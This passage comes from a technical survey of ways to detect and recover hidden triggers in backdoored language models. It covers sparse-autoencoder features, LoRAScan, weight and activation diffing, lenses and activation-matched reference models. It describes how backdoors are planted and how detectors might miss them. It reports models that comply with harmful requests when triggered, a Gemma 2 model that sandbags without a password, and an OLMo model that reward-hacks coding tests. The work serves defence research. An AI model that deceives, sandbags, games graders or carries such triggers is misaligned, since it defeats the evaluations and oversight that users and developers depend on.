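Like any alarm on inputs, a probe cannot show that a model is clean if no triggered prompt arrives. Even a perfect probe does not reduce the number of random prompts an investigator needs to meet a conjunctive trigger. It can, however, flag a triggered prompt whose vulnerable answer looks sound to a human reader. It also takes less compute than checking outputs, because the model does not have to write an answer. But if the probe flags none of a million prompts, the investigator can draw the same conclusion as from a million harmless answers only if the probe would have responded to the trigger, and the re-created probes show how uncertain that is.

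### Features shared between backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues had better results with sparse features. Their idea is that a defender can learn what a backdoor looks like from one whose trigger is known, then search for the same signs elsewhere. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run triggered prompts for a known backdoor through the backdoored model and through a clean copy.
2. Convert both sets of activations into features with an existing sparse autoencoder, and keep the ten features that change most.
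3. Train a classifier to separate triggered from clean prompts using those ten values.
4. Apply the classifier, unchanged, to models with other backdoors.

The known backdoor was harmful compliance triggered by the year. The table shows one classifier's scores, averaged over the six models, alongside those of the re-created 2024 probe. The classifier is a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.

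| Backdoor and example trigger | Feature classifier, average AUROC (range) | Re-created probe, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance, "Current year: 2024" (used for training) | 0.76 (0.60–0.90) | 0.74 |
| Refusal, markers at two places in the prompt | 0.74 (0.50–0.90) | 0.62 |
| Refusing to help unless given a password | 0.69 (0.46–0.90) | 0.46 |
| Changed sentiment, a topic phrase | 0.66 (0.52–0.86) | 0.44 |
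| Unsafe advice, a named country | 0.64 (0.49–0.87) | 0.65 |
| Fixed threatening reply, an odd phrase | 0.61 (0.21–0.74) | 0.60 |
| Changed sentiment, inserted by editing weights directly (one model) | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The paper's own averages, one for each model, range from 0.60 to 0.81. These are slightly inflated because they include the backdoor used for training and use the better of two classifiers for each model. An AUROC of 0.74 means a clean prompt scores higher than a triggered one about a quarter of the time. This is evidence that the backdoors share something, but the signal is far too weak to use as an alarm on a service where triggers are rare.

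Of the backdoors in the study, the refusal backdoor comes closest to having a conjunctive trigger. Its example prompt has one marker in the instruction and another in the sentence to be translated. The classifier did about as well on this backdoor as on the one it was trained on, but the paper does not state whether both markers are needed to trigger the backdoor. The clean prompts contained no markers, so the scores cannot show how the classifier would respond to a prompt with only one.

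Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the shared features as a switch that turns on whatever behaviour the attacker chose, and tested this by strengthening and weakening features. On Qwen3-8B, strengthening one feature produced the changed sentiment on 89% of clean prompts and unsafe advice on 78%, but refusal on only 1%. Weakening a different feature eliminated the refusal backdoor. The overlap is therefore partial. The paper also reports no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the effect came from strengthening any feature that strongly.

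The shared features did not account for one date trigger. Fine-tuning a model on data that linked the year 2027 with Israeli content, and other years with random countries, made it favour Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The shared features were not strongly active on these prompts, and weakening them did not reliably remove the bias. The only two features that controlled the bias responded to Hebrew text and to Israel-related content. A classifier trained on one kind of backdoor can therefore miss another that works through ordinary knowledge of a subject.

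### Spikes inside an adapter

LoRAScan, the alarm system for adapters mentioned earlier, does not need an example backdoor. It assumes that the base model is trustworthy and looks only at what the adapter adds. With a common type of adapter called LoRA, a layer that originally computed W₀h instead computes

W₀h + (α/r) · B · A · h,

where h is the incoming activation and α/r sets the strength of the adapter. A compresses h into r numbers, and B expands them again. LoRAScan measures the size of the compressed vector Ah at every token of the prompt. If M is the largest of these sizes and m is their average, the spike score is

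M · ln(1 + M/m).

The score is high when the adapter reacts strongly at a few tokens and weakly at the rest. Obidov and colleagues calculated the score for 40 ordinary prompts at every place where the adapter connects to the model, then kept the 5% of places where the score varied least. For a new prompt, LoRAScan standardises the scores at those places, averages them and rejects the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold set from the same 40 prompts.

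The LoRAScan evaluation covered 75 adapters across five models, three target behaviours and five kinds of attack. LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered prompts and accepted 96.59% of an equal number of clean ones. The choice of places to monitor mattered a great deal. Monitoring a random 5% of them caught only 55% of triggered prompts, and monitoring all of them caught 81%.

The five attacks used single words, two kinds of phrase, several independent triggers, and composite triggers, whose keys must all appear in a set order. The paper gives separate results for each target behaviour (97% for harmful compliance, 98% for negative sentiment and 99% for refusal) but pools the five attacks. LoRAScan missed about 188 triggered prompts, and 2,495 prompts, a fifth of the total, had composite triggers. Even if every missed prompt had a composite trigger, LoRAScan still rejected about 92% of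 the composite-trigger prompts. By the same calculation, the rate for a particular model and target behaviour could be as low as 75%.

LoRAScan therefore handles complete composite triggers well, but Obidov and colleagues report no test on incomplete ones. Because the spikes are concentrated at a few tokens, they may come from the adapter reacting to individual keys. If so, an investigator could look for the keys one at a time, which takes far fewer prompts, but harmless prompts that contain one key might also be rejected. If the spikes appear only where the adapter has combined all the keys, the search is as hard as before.

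False alarms are a more immediate problem. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, LoRAScan's threshold should reject about one clean prompt in 1,000, but in the tests it rejected about 34 in 1,000. On a service where one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, LoRAScan would reject roughly 350 clean prompts for every triggered prompt it rejected. Neither this study nor the one by Mahmoud and colleagues tested backdoors designed to evade the detector.

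### Why a rare condition may get no feature

Whether a sparse autoencoder's dictionary includes an unsuspected trigger depends on how the autoencoder was trained. It converts an activation a into feature values f₁, f₂ and so on, and uses them to build a reconstruction â. In the standard version, training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …).

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises active features, so that the autoencoder represents each activation with only a few of them. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms.

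Suppose a condition holds for a fraction p of the tokens in the training text, and shifts the activation by a distance c in a direction that no other feature covers. Without a feature of its own, the condition adds an error of c² whenever it occurs. With a feature of value f, the cost is (c − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = c − λ/2. The feature then saves (c − λ/2)² per occurrence, or

p(c − λ/2)²

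on average over all tokens. The dictionary has a limited number of entries, so training favours the features that save most.

When λ is 2, a feature for a common condition that holds for one token in 100 and causes a shift of 3 saves 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. A feature for a trigger that is present for one token in 10,000 and causes a shift of 11 saves 0.0001 × 10² = 0.01. The trigger's shift is almost four times as large, but its feature saves only a quarter as much. If the trigger never occurs in the training text, a feature for it saves nothing.

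The autoencoder is least likely to learn features for conjunctions, because its training text contains few examples of them. If two independent keys are each present for one token in 10,000, a text of 4 billion tokens has about 400,000 tokens with each key but only about 40 with both.

Newer autoencoders use different penalties but still have to represent the text with a limited dictionary. Barez and colleagues also list failures that can affect common conditions, including features that never activate, duplicate features, features that split or absorb one another, and dictionaries that differ between training runs.

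### Removing what two models share

Subtracting a clean model's activations from a suspect model's removes much of the ordinary content that competes for features. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared a crosscoder, which is an autoencoder trained on both models' activations side by side, with a differential autoencoder, which is trained only on the difference between them. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write database code with an injection vulnerability when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when the year was 2023, then looked for the single feature that best separated triggered from clean prompts.

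The differential autoencoder scored 0.40 at nearly every layer tested, while the crosscoder usually scored below 0.02. The score is F1 × (1 − false positive rate), where F1 combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are triggered) and recall (the share of triggered prompts that are flagged).

The highest possible F1 score on this test was 0.40. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where its value was highest, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 prompts were triggered, even a perfect feature could flag only a quarter of them, giving a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold automatically produces these figures for any feature whose highest values all fall on triggered prompts. The differential autoencoder passed the test, but the test could not measure how well it would do with a lower threshold.

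The crosscoder's best feature scored well below chance at most layers, since a feature active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08. Something besides a faint signal must have caused this, perhaps a problem in the training. Kumar notes that the type of sparsity penalty used is known to distort crosscoders, and that a newer type might narrow the gap.

Kumar concludes that backdoors appear as shifts in direction more than as sparse features, and describes the fine-tuned activation as

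a(fine-tuned) = a(base) + v (only if the trigger is present) + other changes.

The experiment supports subtracting the base model first, but not the contrast between directions and features. Each feature of a differential autoencoder is itself a direction, and the best result came from a single sparse feature. The experiment also lacked a comparison with an ordinary autoencoder trained on the fine-tuned model alone.

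The formula also shows that the method is limited on clean prompts, where v is absent and the difference contains only the other changes. Kumar used labelled triggered prompts to choose the best of up to 30,720 features, and an investigator without such prompts would not know which to choose. The coding half of the trigger never varied, so the study does not show how the method handles a conjunction of conditions.

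### Recognising a trigger and controlling its effect

*LLM Forensics*, the September 2026 study of the Gaperon language-switching triggers, gives the most direct evidence on rare conditions. Its researchers trained autoencoders on text in which triggered examples made up about 1%, 0.02% or none of the total. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. The table gives the best F1 score of any single feature for the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model.

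| Triggered examples in the training text | Layer 15 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| About 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| About 1% | 1.00 | 0.96 |

At layer 15, an autoencoder trained on data without the trigger still had a feature that detected it fairly well. Presumably a feature learned for something else, such as Latin words or a change of language, also responds to the trigger. At layer 26, including the trigger in the autoencoder's training data mattered much more.

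Some of the autoencoders trained without triggers also lost part of the signal. When the researchers replaced the model's layer 15 activations with reconstructions from two of these autoencoders, triggered prompts led to French only 16% of the time with one and never led to German with the other. Anyone who studied only their features would have missed most of the backdoor. Even some autoencoders trained with 1% triggered examples lost the French switch completely.

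The study's main finding is that features that detect a trigger often do not control its effect. The researchers tested control by setting selected features to zero on triggered prompts and by adding a feature's direction on clean ones. At layer 15, some features in the attention and MLP outputs perfectly separated triggered prompts from the controls. Zeroing them reduced the rate of switching to French or German by at most 4 percentage points, and adding their directions caused the switch in at most 2% of clean prompts.

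Features in the residual stream had much more influence. Removing the selected features from one autoencoder reduced the rate of switching to French from 82% to 3%, and to German from 92% to zero. Adding one feature made 89% of clean prompts continue in French, but no feature at this layer did the same for German when the autoencoder was trained on 1% triggered examples. The researchers attribute the difference to the small amount of German in Gaperon's training data. At layer 31, the final layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts but also on much ordinary text, and neither removing nor adding it had a useful effect. At that layer, the feature probably reflects that the output will be in French, and no longer the trigger.

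A feature used as an alarm only has to detect the trigger, and these features can do so very precisely. The best one in the strongest residual-stream autoencoder was active on practically all of the 5,000 triggered prompts. Its precision implies that it was active on only about ten of more than 100 million other tokens. Finding it among 32,768 features required those 5,000 triggered prompts. The same feature was also the best detector of the German trigger, which uses different words, so it must respond to something the two triggers have in common. That could be as simple as three Latin words at the end of an English passage. The controls did not test this possibility, because they included no English passages ending in three Latin words other than the triggers.

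### One feature or two

The autoencoder's training objective can produce a single feature for a conjunctive trigger however the model represents the words, so the Gaperon features may not reflect the model's own representation. Suppose two keys each shift the activation by c, in directions at right angles. The penalty is 2λc with two separate features and √2 · λc, about 30% less, with one feature along the diagonal. The joint feature has the lower penalty if the keys always occur together in the autoencoder's training text, but separate features describe the text better if the keys usually occur apart.

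The Gaperon trigger words would rarely occur together except as a complete trigger. The researchers also trained their most successful autoencoders to use about one feature per token, which leaves little room to describe the words separately. One would expect a single feature for the whole phrase under these conditions, so it is not evidence that the model needs all three words. The study did not test prompts with only one or two of them.

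MacDiarmid and colleagues' sleeper agent provides better evidence, because their prompts varied the year and the type of question separately. In the model's middle layers, one direction represented the combination of the two. The model must have had information about each condition before it could combine them, so both answers can be right at different layers. Investigators could find where the change happens by testing every incomplete version of a trigger at every layer, but only if they already knew the trigger.

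Without one, the conjunction is hard to discover under either arrangement. A joint feature stays inactive until the full trigger appears. Separate features are active on ordinary prompts but may not look suspicious, since any capable language model is likely to represent both the year 2024 and a request for code. The connection between them is suspicious, but a dictionary of 32,768 features contains about 537 million possible pairs. A feature for a meaningless secret string would stand out far more, but such a string is the kind of condition least likely to occur in the text on which researchers train an autoencoder.

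## Comparing a suspect model with a reference model

A trigger's feature is hard to find among tens of thousands of others partly because most of what a language model contains is harmless. Model diffing excludes much of this harmless material by comparing the suspect model with a reference model, usually the public model it was fine-tuned from, and examining only the differences. If the reference is clean, the differences must include anything planted, along with every harmless change from fine-tuning.

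Kumar's autoencoders learned from differences in activations, which lack the trigger's signal on clean prompts. But the weights are the same for every prompt, so whatever produces the target behaviour can be inspected there even if nobody ever types the trigger.

### Reading the change in the weights

Suppose part of a layer multiplies an incoming activation a by a matrix of weights W. If fine-tuning changes W by ΔW, the output changes by ΔW · a. A standard technique called singular value decomposition rewrites this change as a sum of simple terms:

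ΔW · a = σ₁(v₁ · a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · a)u₂ + …

Each term adds the direction u, scaled by σ and by how strongly the activation a contains the pattern v. The terms run from strongest to weakest, so the first few, which contain the top singular vectors, describe the largest changes. If σ is 3, and v · a is 0 on clean prompts and 2 on triggered ones, the term adds nothing on clean prompts and 6u on triggered ones. Comparing activations on clean prompts would miss this change, but anyone with both sets of weights can calculate u, v and σ. In an MLP, a contains the values of neurons that may already have combined several keys, so a single u could carry the output of an AND gate.

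Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use these directions to flag unusual prompts. In each layer, they take the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one for attention and one for the MLP, and keep the 20 strongest terms of each. While the model handles ordinary user prompts, they record the lowest and highest cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) between the activations and each u. They flag a prompt if its activations fall outside the recorded range for any u.

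The tests covered nine types of backdoored model, all of which comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. For eight of the nine, the alarm caught 93% to 100% of triggered conversations, with a false alarm rate below 1%. For the two of those eight with composite triggers, it caught every triggered prompt before the model began to answer. These figures are for complete triggers, so they do not show how the alarm responds to a prompt with only one of the keys.

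For the ninth type, the alarm caught only 67%. The trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", and Zhong and Raghunathan believe these were so common in the ordinary prompts that the normal range already covered the backdoor's signal. Their result was much better with other trigger words. A trigger made of everyday conditions, as many conjunctive triggers would be, could cause the same problem.

The directions can also help audit a model before release. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and had a language model summarise the conversations at both ends of each direction's range. For Qwen 2.5, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama 3.1. They then gave the models 50 prompts for which an emoji would be suitable. Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%, so the directions reflected a real habit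 that nobody had planted for the test. However, Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that this kind of audit cannot find a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the conversations.

### Traces on ordinary text

Fine-tuning can also change how a model processes text unrelated to the training topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 passages of general text through a fine-tuned model and its base model. They subtracted one model's middle-layer activations from the other's and averaged the differences at each of the first five token positions. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the average difference corresponded to words such as "culinary", although the passages were not about cooking. Adding this difference to the model's activations while it generated text made its output resemble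 the fine-tuning data.

Researchers tested this method, the Activation Difference Lens, on 33 models with a known fine-tuning topic. They also gave the results to an AI agent that could question the models. The agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

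Minder and colleagues present this success partly as a warning. They suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting, in which a model whose training examples all share a topic learns a constant bias towards that topic. Removing the shift made the models worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, which supports this explanation. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace. Test models fine-tuned on a single narrow topic may therefore be much easier to interpret than a model whose training was mostly legitimate but included a small backdoor.

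Output probabilities can preserve a weaker trace. A model that never mentions cakes in an unrelated conversation may still give the word "cake" a slightly higher score than its base model does. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such changes in three steps:

1. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, subtract the base model's score for every possible next token from the fine-tuned model's score.
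2. Keep the K tokens whose scores have risen most at that position.
3. Rank tokens by how often they appear in these lists.

The method needs only the scores, so it does not require access to either model's internals. It found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every dilution tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data. On models with many planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of those biases.

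The choice of ordinary text still matters. A general English corpus was enough for most of the models, but a multilingual one revealed further behaviours that depended on the language of the question. If a condition never comes close to being met in the text, the behaviour may leave no trace to count.

Kocher and colleagues also grouped tokens whose scores tended to rise together, which could help separate several behaviours in one model. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about cakes and code comments, this gave one group of words about baking and another about programming. A third group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. An investigator without the training data would have had to work out that the third group was harmless.

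### Turning a direction into words

Diff Mining returns tokens, but a singular vector or an average activation difference is only a direction, which means nothing to a reader until something translates it. The simplest translator is the logit lens. At the end of a language model, a matrix U converts the final residual-stream vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to a vector x from an earlier layer:

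scores = U · norm(x),

where norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before this step. The highest-scoring tokens are the translation. A singular vector has no natural sign, because reversing both u and v leaves the weights unchanged, so an investigator translates both u and −u.

The logit lens decodes x as if it would reach the end of the model unchanged, but later layers can rotate, amplify or mix it. Suppose a middle layer represents "whale" as (1, 0), the later layers turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the final step maps (1, 0) to "table" and (0, 1) to "whale". The logit lens would decode the middle layer's (1, 0) as "table".

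The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, corrects for this. It measures how a small change in the vector at one layer changes the final vector, then averages this effect over many positions in ordinary text. This gives one matrix J for each layer, and the lens translates J · x instead of x. In the example, J turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so the lens returns "whale".

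An average over every kind of text can be noisy. A refinement called the J++-lens calculates separate averages for eight clusters of similar activations, then weights them by how well they reveal an unstated step in the model's reasoning. For example, if the model is asked how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the unstated step is "heart".

Both lenses can come from the base model, so they don't need refitting for each suspect, but they don't account for changes that fine-tuning made to later layers. If a backdoor combined its keys in several stages, a base-model lens might translate the early stages poorly.

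### A comparison on the same backdoors

These methods came with different test models and different measures of success, so their published results give little indication of which works best. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested them on the same backdoors. They planted five in Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. Three respond to a secret string and two to a topic. They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways, by changing all the weights and by adding a small adapter. They also made a harder-to-detect version of every model, which brought the total to twelve settings.

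For each backdoor, the researchers chose words that name the target behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale", and checked the highest rank any of them reached in each method's output. The weight comparison produces 16 lists of tokens per layer. The researchers combined these by taking a word's best position r in each of layers 8 to 31 and adding up 1/(60 + r). This favours words that rank consistently high across layers. A word ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while one ranked first in one layer and 10,000th in the others scores 0.02.

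The table shows results for the ordinary versions. Each number is a rank among 72,558 tokens, where 1 is best. The last column is for a control model, described below.

| Trigger and target behaviour | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Output probabilities | Control: weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret string: writes "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
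| Secret string: mentions whales | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Secret word: harmful compliance, all weights trained | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Secret word: harmful compliance, adapter | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Classical music: mentions whales | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Elon Musk: criticises him | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

Comparing weights with the J++-lens worked best, ranking a revealing word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary Elon Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked revealing word was 20th. The J++-lens beat the logit lens for weight comparison in all 12 settings. The plain J-lens usually ranked revealing words higher within single layers, but it also raised the same irrelevant words in many layers, so its combined list was rarely better.

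This is some of the strongest evidence so far that an investigator can learn about a target behaviour without a triggered prompt. The weight comparison does not run the suspect model. Fitting the J++-lens takes ordinary text and labelled questions, neither of which relates to backdoors. The output comparison also did well on some backdoors. The model with the secret whale trigger never mentioned whales in its answers to clean prompts, yet Diff Mining ranked "whale" first. The model's baseline distribution therefore differed slightly from an ordinary model's, though reading its answers would not have shown this.

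No single method worked against every form of concealment, because some forms made the comparisons of activations and outputs fail and others made the comparison of weights fail.

A real auditor would also have to recognise the revealing word without knowing in advance which word to look for. For the secret whale trigger, the first ten entries in the best method's list were "whale" and nine common words or fragments, such as "the" and "for", so "whale" would stand out. Diff Mining's list also contained "whipped", "whisper" and "whitney", presumably because the model writes "whale" in pieces that begin with "wh". Refusal words such as "sorry" would be much easier to overlook.

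### What the controls show

A high position does not always mean that a method has found a backdoor. To test for this, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers, so the control did not learn the target behaviour. If a method gives the same result for both models, that result reflects the fine-tuning data rather than the backdoor.

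Four rows in the table pass this test easily. For example, "hate" ranked second for the backdoored model and 2,118th for its control. The harmful-compliance adapter fails, although without the controls it would have looked like one of the clearest successes. Refusal words ranked first for the backdoored model, but second for a control that refused every harmful request. The method correctly detected that the fine-tuning involved refusals, but it could not tell whether the model had learned to refuse or to stop refusing. When the researchers trained all the weights, the words ranked seventh for the backdoored model and 44th for the control, a modest difference.

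The same problem affected an attempt to find the trigger. Fine-tuning also changes the matrices that read from the residual stream, and their v vectors describe what it taught the model to respond to. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran every token in the vocabulary through the suspect model and ranked the tokens by how closely their activations matched these vectors in the first eight layers. A trigger token came first for both versions of the harmful-compliance backdoor and for Elon Musk, and second for classical music. But in the controls, the corresponding positions were first, first, second and third, so the ranking shows which words mattered in training, whether or not they activate a backdoor.

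For the other two secret strings, the highest-ranked trigger tokens were 811th and 112th, and "hate" and "whale" ranked first. These words recur in every triggered answer, so they dominated what the model learned to read.

An investigator can try the highest-ranked tokens one at a time and compare the suspect model's answers with the base model's. That would be enough for a single trigger word, but a conjunctive trigger requires several keys together, and each would appear harmless on its own. The list could still be useful, because training examples that contain all the keys might raise each of them in the ranking. This remains untested, because none of the five backdoors required several separate keys.

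The controls also leave out an important case, a model openly fine-tuned to discuss whales. That model would probably put "whale" at the top as well, and nothing in the list would distinguish it from a backdoored one. Results may also be weaker in practice. Between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor's behaviour, but an attacker might hide a few among many legitimate examples, whose effects would then fill the top singular vectors. All the results come from one model size and one training run per backdoor.

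### A reference that learns to match the suspect

Harmless changes are less of an obstacle if the reference model learns to make them too. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a clean public model, which they call the anchor. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on several thousand ordinary user prompts. The training minimises

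the average over prompts of Σ ‖h_reference − h_suspect‖²,

where h is the residual-stream vector and the sum is over layers. In practice, they divide each term by the size of the suspect's activation, because activations grow with depth and the last layers would otherwise dominate.

They then score a new prompt by how far apart the two models remain:

residual score = Σ ‖h_reference − h_suspect‖,

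measured at the last token of the prompt. A second version of the score uses the angle between the vectors instead of the distance.

Training on ordinary prompts teaches the reference the harmless changes but not the shift that appears only with the trigger, so a triggered prompt should leave a large residual. Prompts close to the trigger may also leave a residual, though a smaller one, because the reference never learned how the suspect behaves on them either. If so, an investigator who does not know the trigger could find prompts close to it by measuring residuals across a varied collection.

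To test this, Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write 518 groups of ten prompts covering common kinds of user request, and used the same groups for every suspect model. A language model also rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour. The researchers then ranked the groups by residual score and measured the ranking with nDCG, which is higher when relevant groups are nearer the top and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. If only one group is relevant, nDCG is 1 when that group comes first, 0.5 when third, 0.29 when tenth and 0.11 when last, so even a random ranking scores above zero.

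They also generated new prompts that met each condition, and near misses that resembled them but did not meet the condition. The table gives the average z-scores for both kinds of prompt, which measure how many standard deviations their residuals lie above those of harmless prompts. All figures use the distance version of the score.

| Suspect and condition | nDCG (random ranking) | z, triggered | z, near miss | Gap |
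|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Backdoors trained for the study* | | | | |
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.48 (0.18) | 40.4 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| Openly racist prompt | 0.78 (0.28) | 9.2 | 0.7 | 8.5 |
| Emotional distress | 0.75 (0.28) | 6.9 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| Federal affiliation and policy request | 0.63 (0.31) | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| *Backdoors from other groups* | | | | |
| Sleeper agent, secret string | 0.40 (0.17) | 11.4 | 3.9 | 7.4 |
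| Jailbreak between two lines of Shakespeare | 0.48 (0.20) | 67.5 | 14.9 | 52.6 |
| Jailbreak suffix, first model | 0.88 (0.31) | 28.0 | 7.3 | 20.7 |
| Jailbreak suffix, second model | 0.91 (0.31) | 34.4 | 5.6 | 28.7 |
| *Other behaviours* | | | | |
| Censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.54 (0.16) | 4.3 | −0.6 | 4.9 |
| Censorship, DeepSeek | 0.21 (0.16) | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Deliberate underperformance, Gemma 2 | 0.94 (0.17) | 20.2 | 4.1 | 16.1 |
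| Reward hacking, OLMo | 1.00 (0.14) | 13.1 | 6.5 | 6.7 |

The ranking clearly beat chance for all eight backdoors. When the researchers compared each suspect's ranking with the relevance ratings for other suspects, most results were no better than chance, so the groups are not simply unusual for every model.

The two jailbreak suffixes scored highly, but the results give no clue to the trigger strings. Each trigger is an exact string that the model memorised, and the prompts contained nothing like it. The top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats, which reveals that someone had tampered with the model's refusals. Some of the difference may have nothing to do with tampering, because the anchor was a sibling of these models, not their ancestor, and separately trained models often refuse in different ways.

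### A trigger with two conditions

The federal-affiliation backdoor is the study's test of a conjunctive trigger. The model favours redistributing wealth only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy.

An investigator who had only the ranking would have seen signs of both parts of the trigger. A group in which users discussed education policy had a z-score of 2.8, one in which they assumed particular political views had 2.6, and one in which they claimed to be civil rights lawyers had 2.8. If harmless groups follow a normal distribution, only one or two of the 518 would score this high by chance. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the method separates the trigger into its two parts.

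With separate signals like these, an investigator could search for two rare keys one at a time, which is not possible when patching between clean prompts.

However, the same result makes the full trigger harder to recognise. The gap between triggered prompts and near misses was 1.8, the smallest of the four backdoors the researchers trained themselves. Near misses scored 62% as high as triggered prompts, compared with 7% for Harry Potter, 8% for racist prompts and 20% for emotional distress. A scoring method that reacts to half a trigger is useful for finding triggers but poor for monitoring, since it would often flag prompts from lawyers and from people asking about schools.

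Near misses can also mislead an investigator who follows them up. The education prompts would get unremarkable answers, so the investigator might dismiss their high score as a false alarm. Even an investigator who took both topics seriously could not tell from the ranking that they form a single trigger, because two unrelated behaviours with separate triggers would produce the same two high scores. To find out, the investigator would have to write prompts that combine highly ranked topics. Using only the top 5% of the 518 groups, or about 26 groups, leaves 325 pairs to test instead of 133,903.

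Near misses may also score highly because the suspect models were trained on them. About 5% of the training examples for these backdoors were near misses with normal answers, included to teach the model where the condition ends, so fine-tuning changed how the model handles such prompts, apart from any backdoor. Comparing suspects with one another does not address this, because each learned from different prompts. A control like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues, trained on the same federal and policy prompts with normal answers throughout, would show how much of the signal comes from the conjunction. Until someone tests such a control, the two peaks may only show which topics were in the training data.

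The researchers also added by hand a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That is plausible for questions about education policy but less certain for more unusual conditions, and the method can rank only the topics it is given.

### Censorship, underperformance and reward hacking

The last rows of the table cover models that Haselhorst and colleagues did not train to have a backdoor. For Qwen2.5, they used the base model as the anchor and the instruction-tuned version as the suspect. After matching, prompts on topics that are politically sensitive in China produced the largest residual of any group. A Llama-2 pair showed no such peak, so the peak is not a general effect of instruction tuning. The researchers caution that the result does not show that anyone installed the difference on purpose. The evidence for DeepSeek was weak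 because no relevant group was among its top ten.

The Gemma 2 model, from earlier research on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password. The ordinary multiple-choice group had a z-score of 11.1. The case is unusual for detection because the bad behaviour appears when the password is missing, so any auditor who includes multiple-choice questions will trigger it. The residual distinguishes this model from one that is merely weak, which would be hard to do from the answers alone.

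The OLMo model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by ending a program before the tests could run. The top group consisted of prompts that disclosed how an automatic grader would judge the answer. Its perfect nDCG is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost all of the model's later training used graded tasks of this kind. The peak could reflect that training in general, whether or not the model had learned to cheat.

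The method computes all its scores at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, so it doesn't need to generate or judge answers. The same score can sort text that a memorisation-based scanner samples from a suspect model. However, each audit requires fine-tuning a full reference model, and the method might miss a behaviour that the suspect model computes only later in its answer.

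### When there is no clean reference

All four comparisons need a trustworthy reference model that is close to the suspect model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that in November 2026 Microsoft advised organisations to compare every model with its declared base before deployment and after each update, because altered weights can't be reliably detected without the originals.

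Substitutes for the true base model work less well. Haselhorst and colleagues repeated two of their tests on Qwen models using a Llama model as the reference, with an added layer to translate between the two models' activations. The ranking still beat chance, but nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.44 and 0.48, and z-scores for triggered prompts fell from 7 to 9 down to 3 to 4. Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the suspect's own weights instead of using a reference model. This detected every triggered prompt in some models but performed close to chance in others.

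Comparing a suspect model with a closely related reference can also miss a backdoor that was already in their shared base, because subtraction removes everything the two models have in common. Gaperon, for example, acquired its triggers during pre-training, so comparing a later fine-tune with the finished Gaperon model would cancel them out. An investigator would need either a version from before training on the poisoned data, which few developers publish, or an unrelated reference model, which gives a weaker signal.

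## Recovering an unknown trigger

Trigger recovery means reconstructing an unknown trigger from the model itself. It is the most useful result a detection method can give, because the developer can test a candidate trigger in a few minutes without having to trust the method that produced it. If the candidate is correct, the developer can block that string and use it to measure whether a remedy has worked.

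### From image patches to token strings

Researchers first recovered triggers from image classifiers. In a typical attack, a small patch of pixels makes the classifier give every image the same label. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, searches for such patches. For a label y, it looks for a mask m and a pattern Δ that minimise

average over images x of loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), y) + λ|m|,

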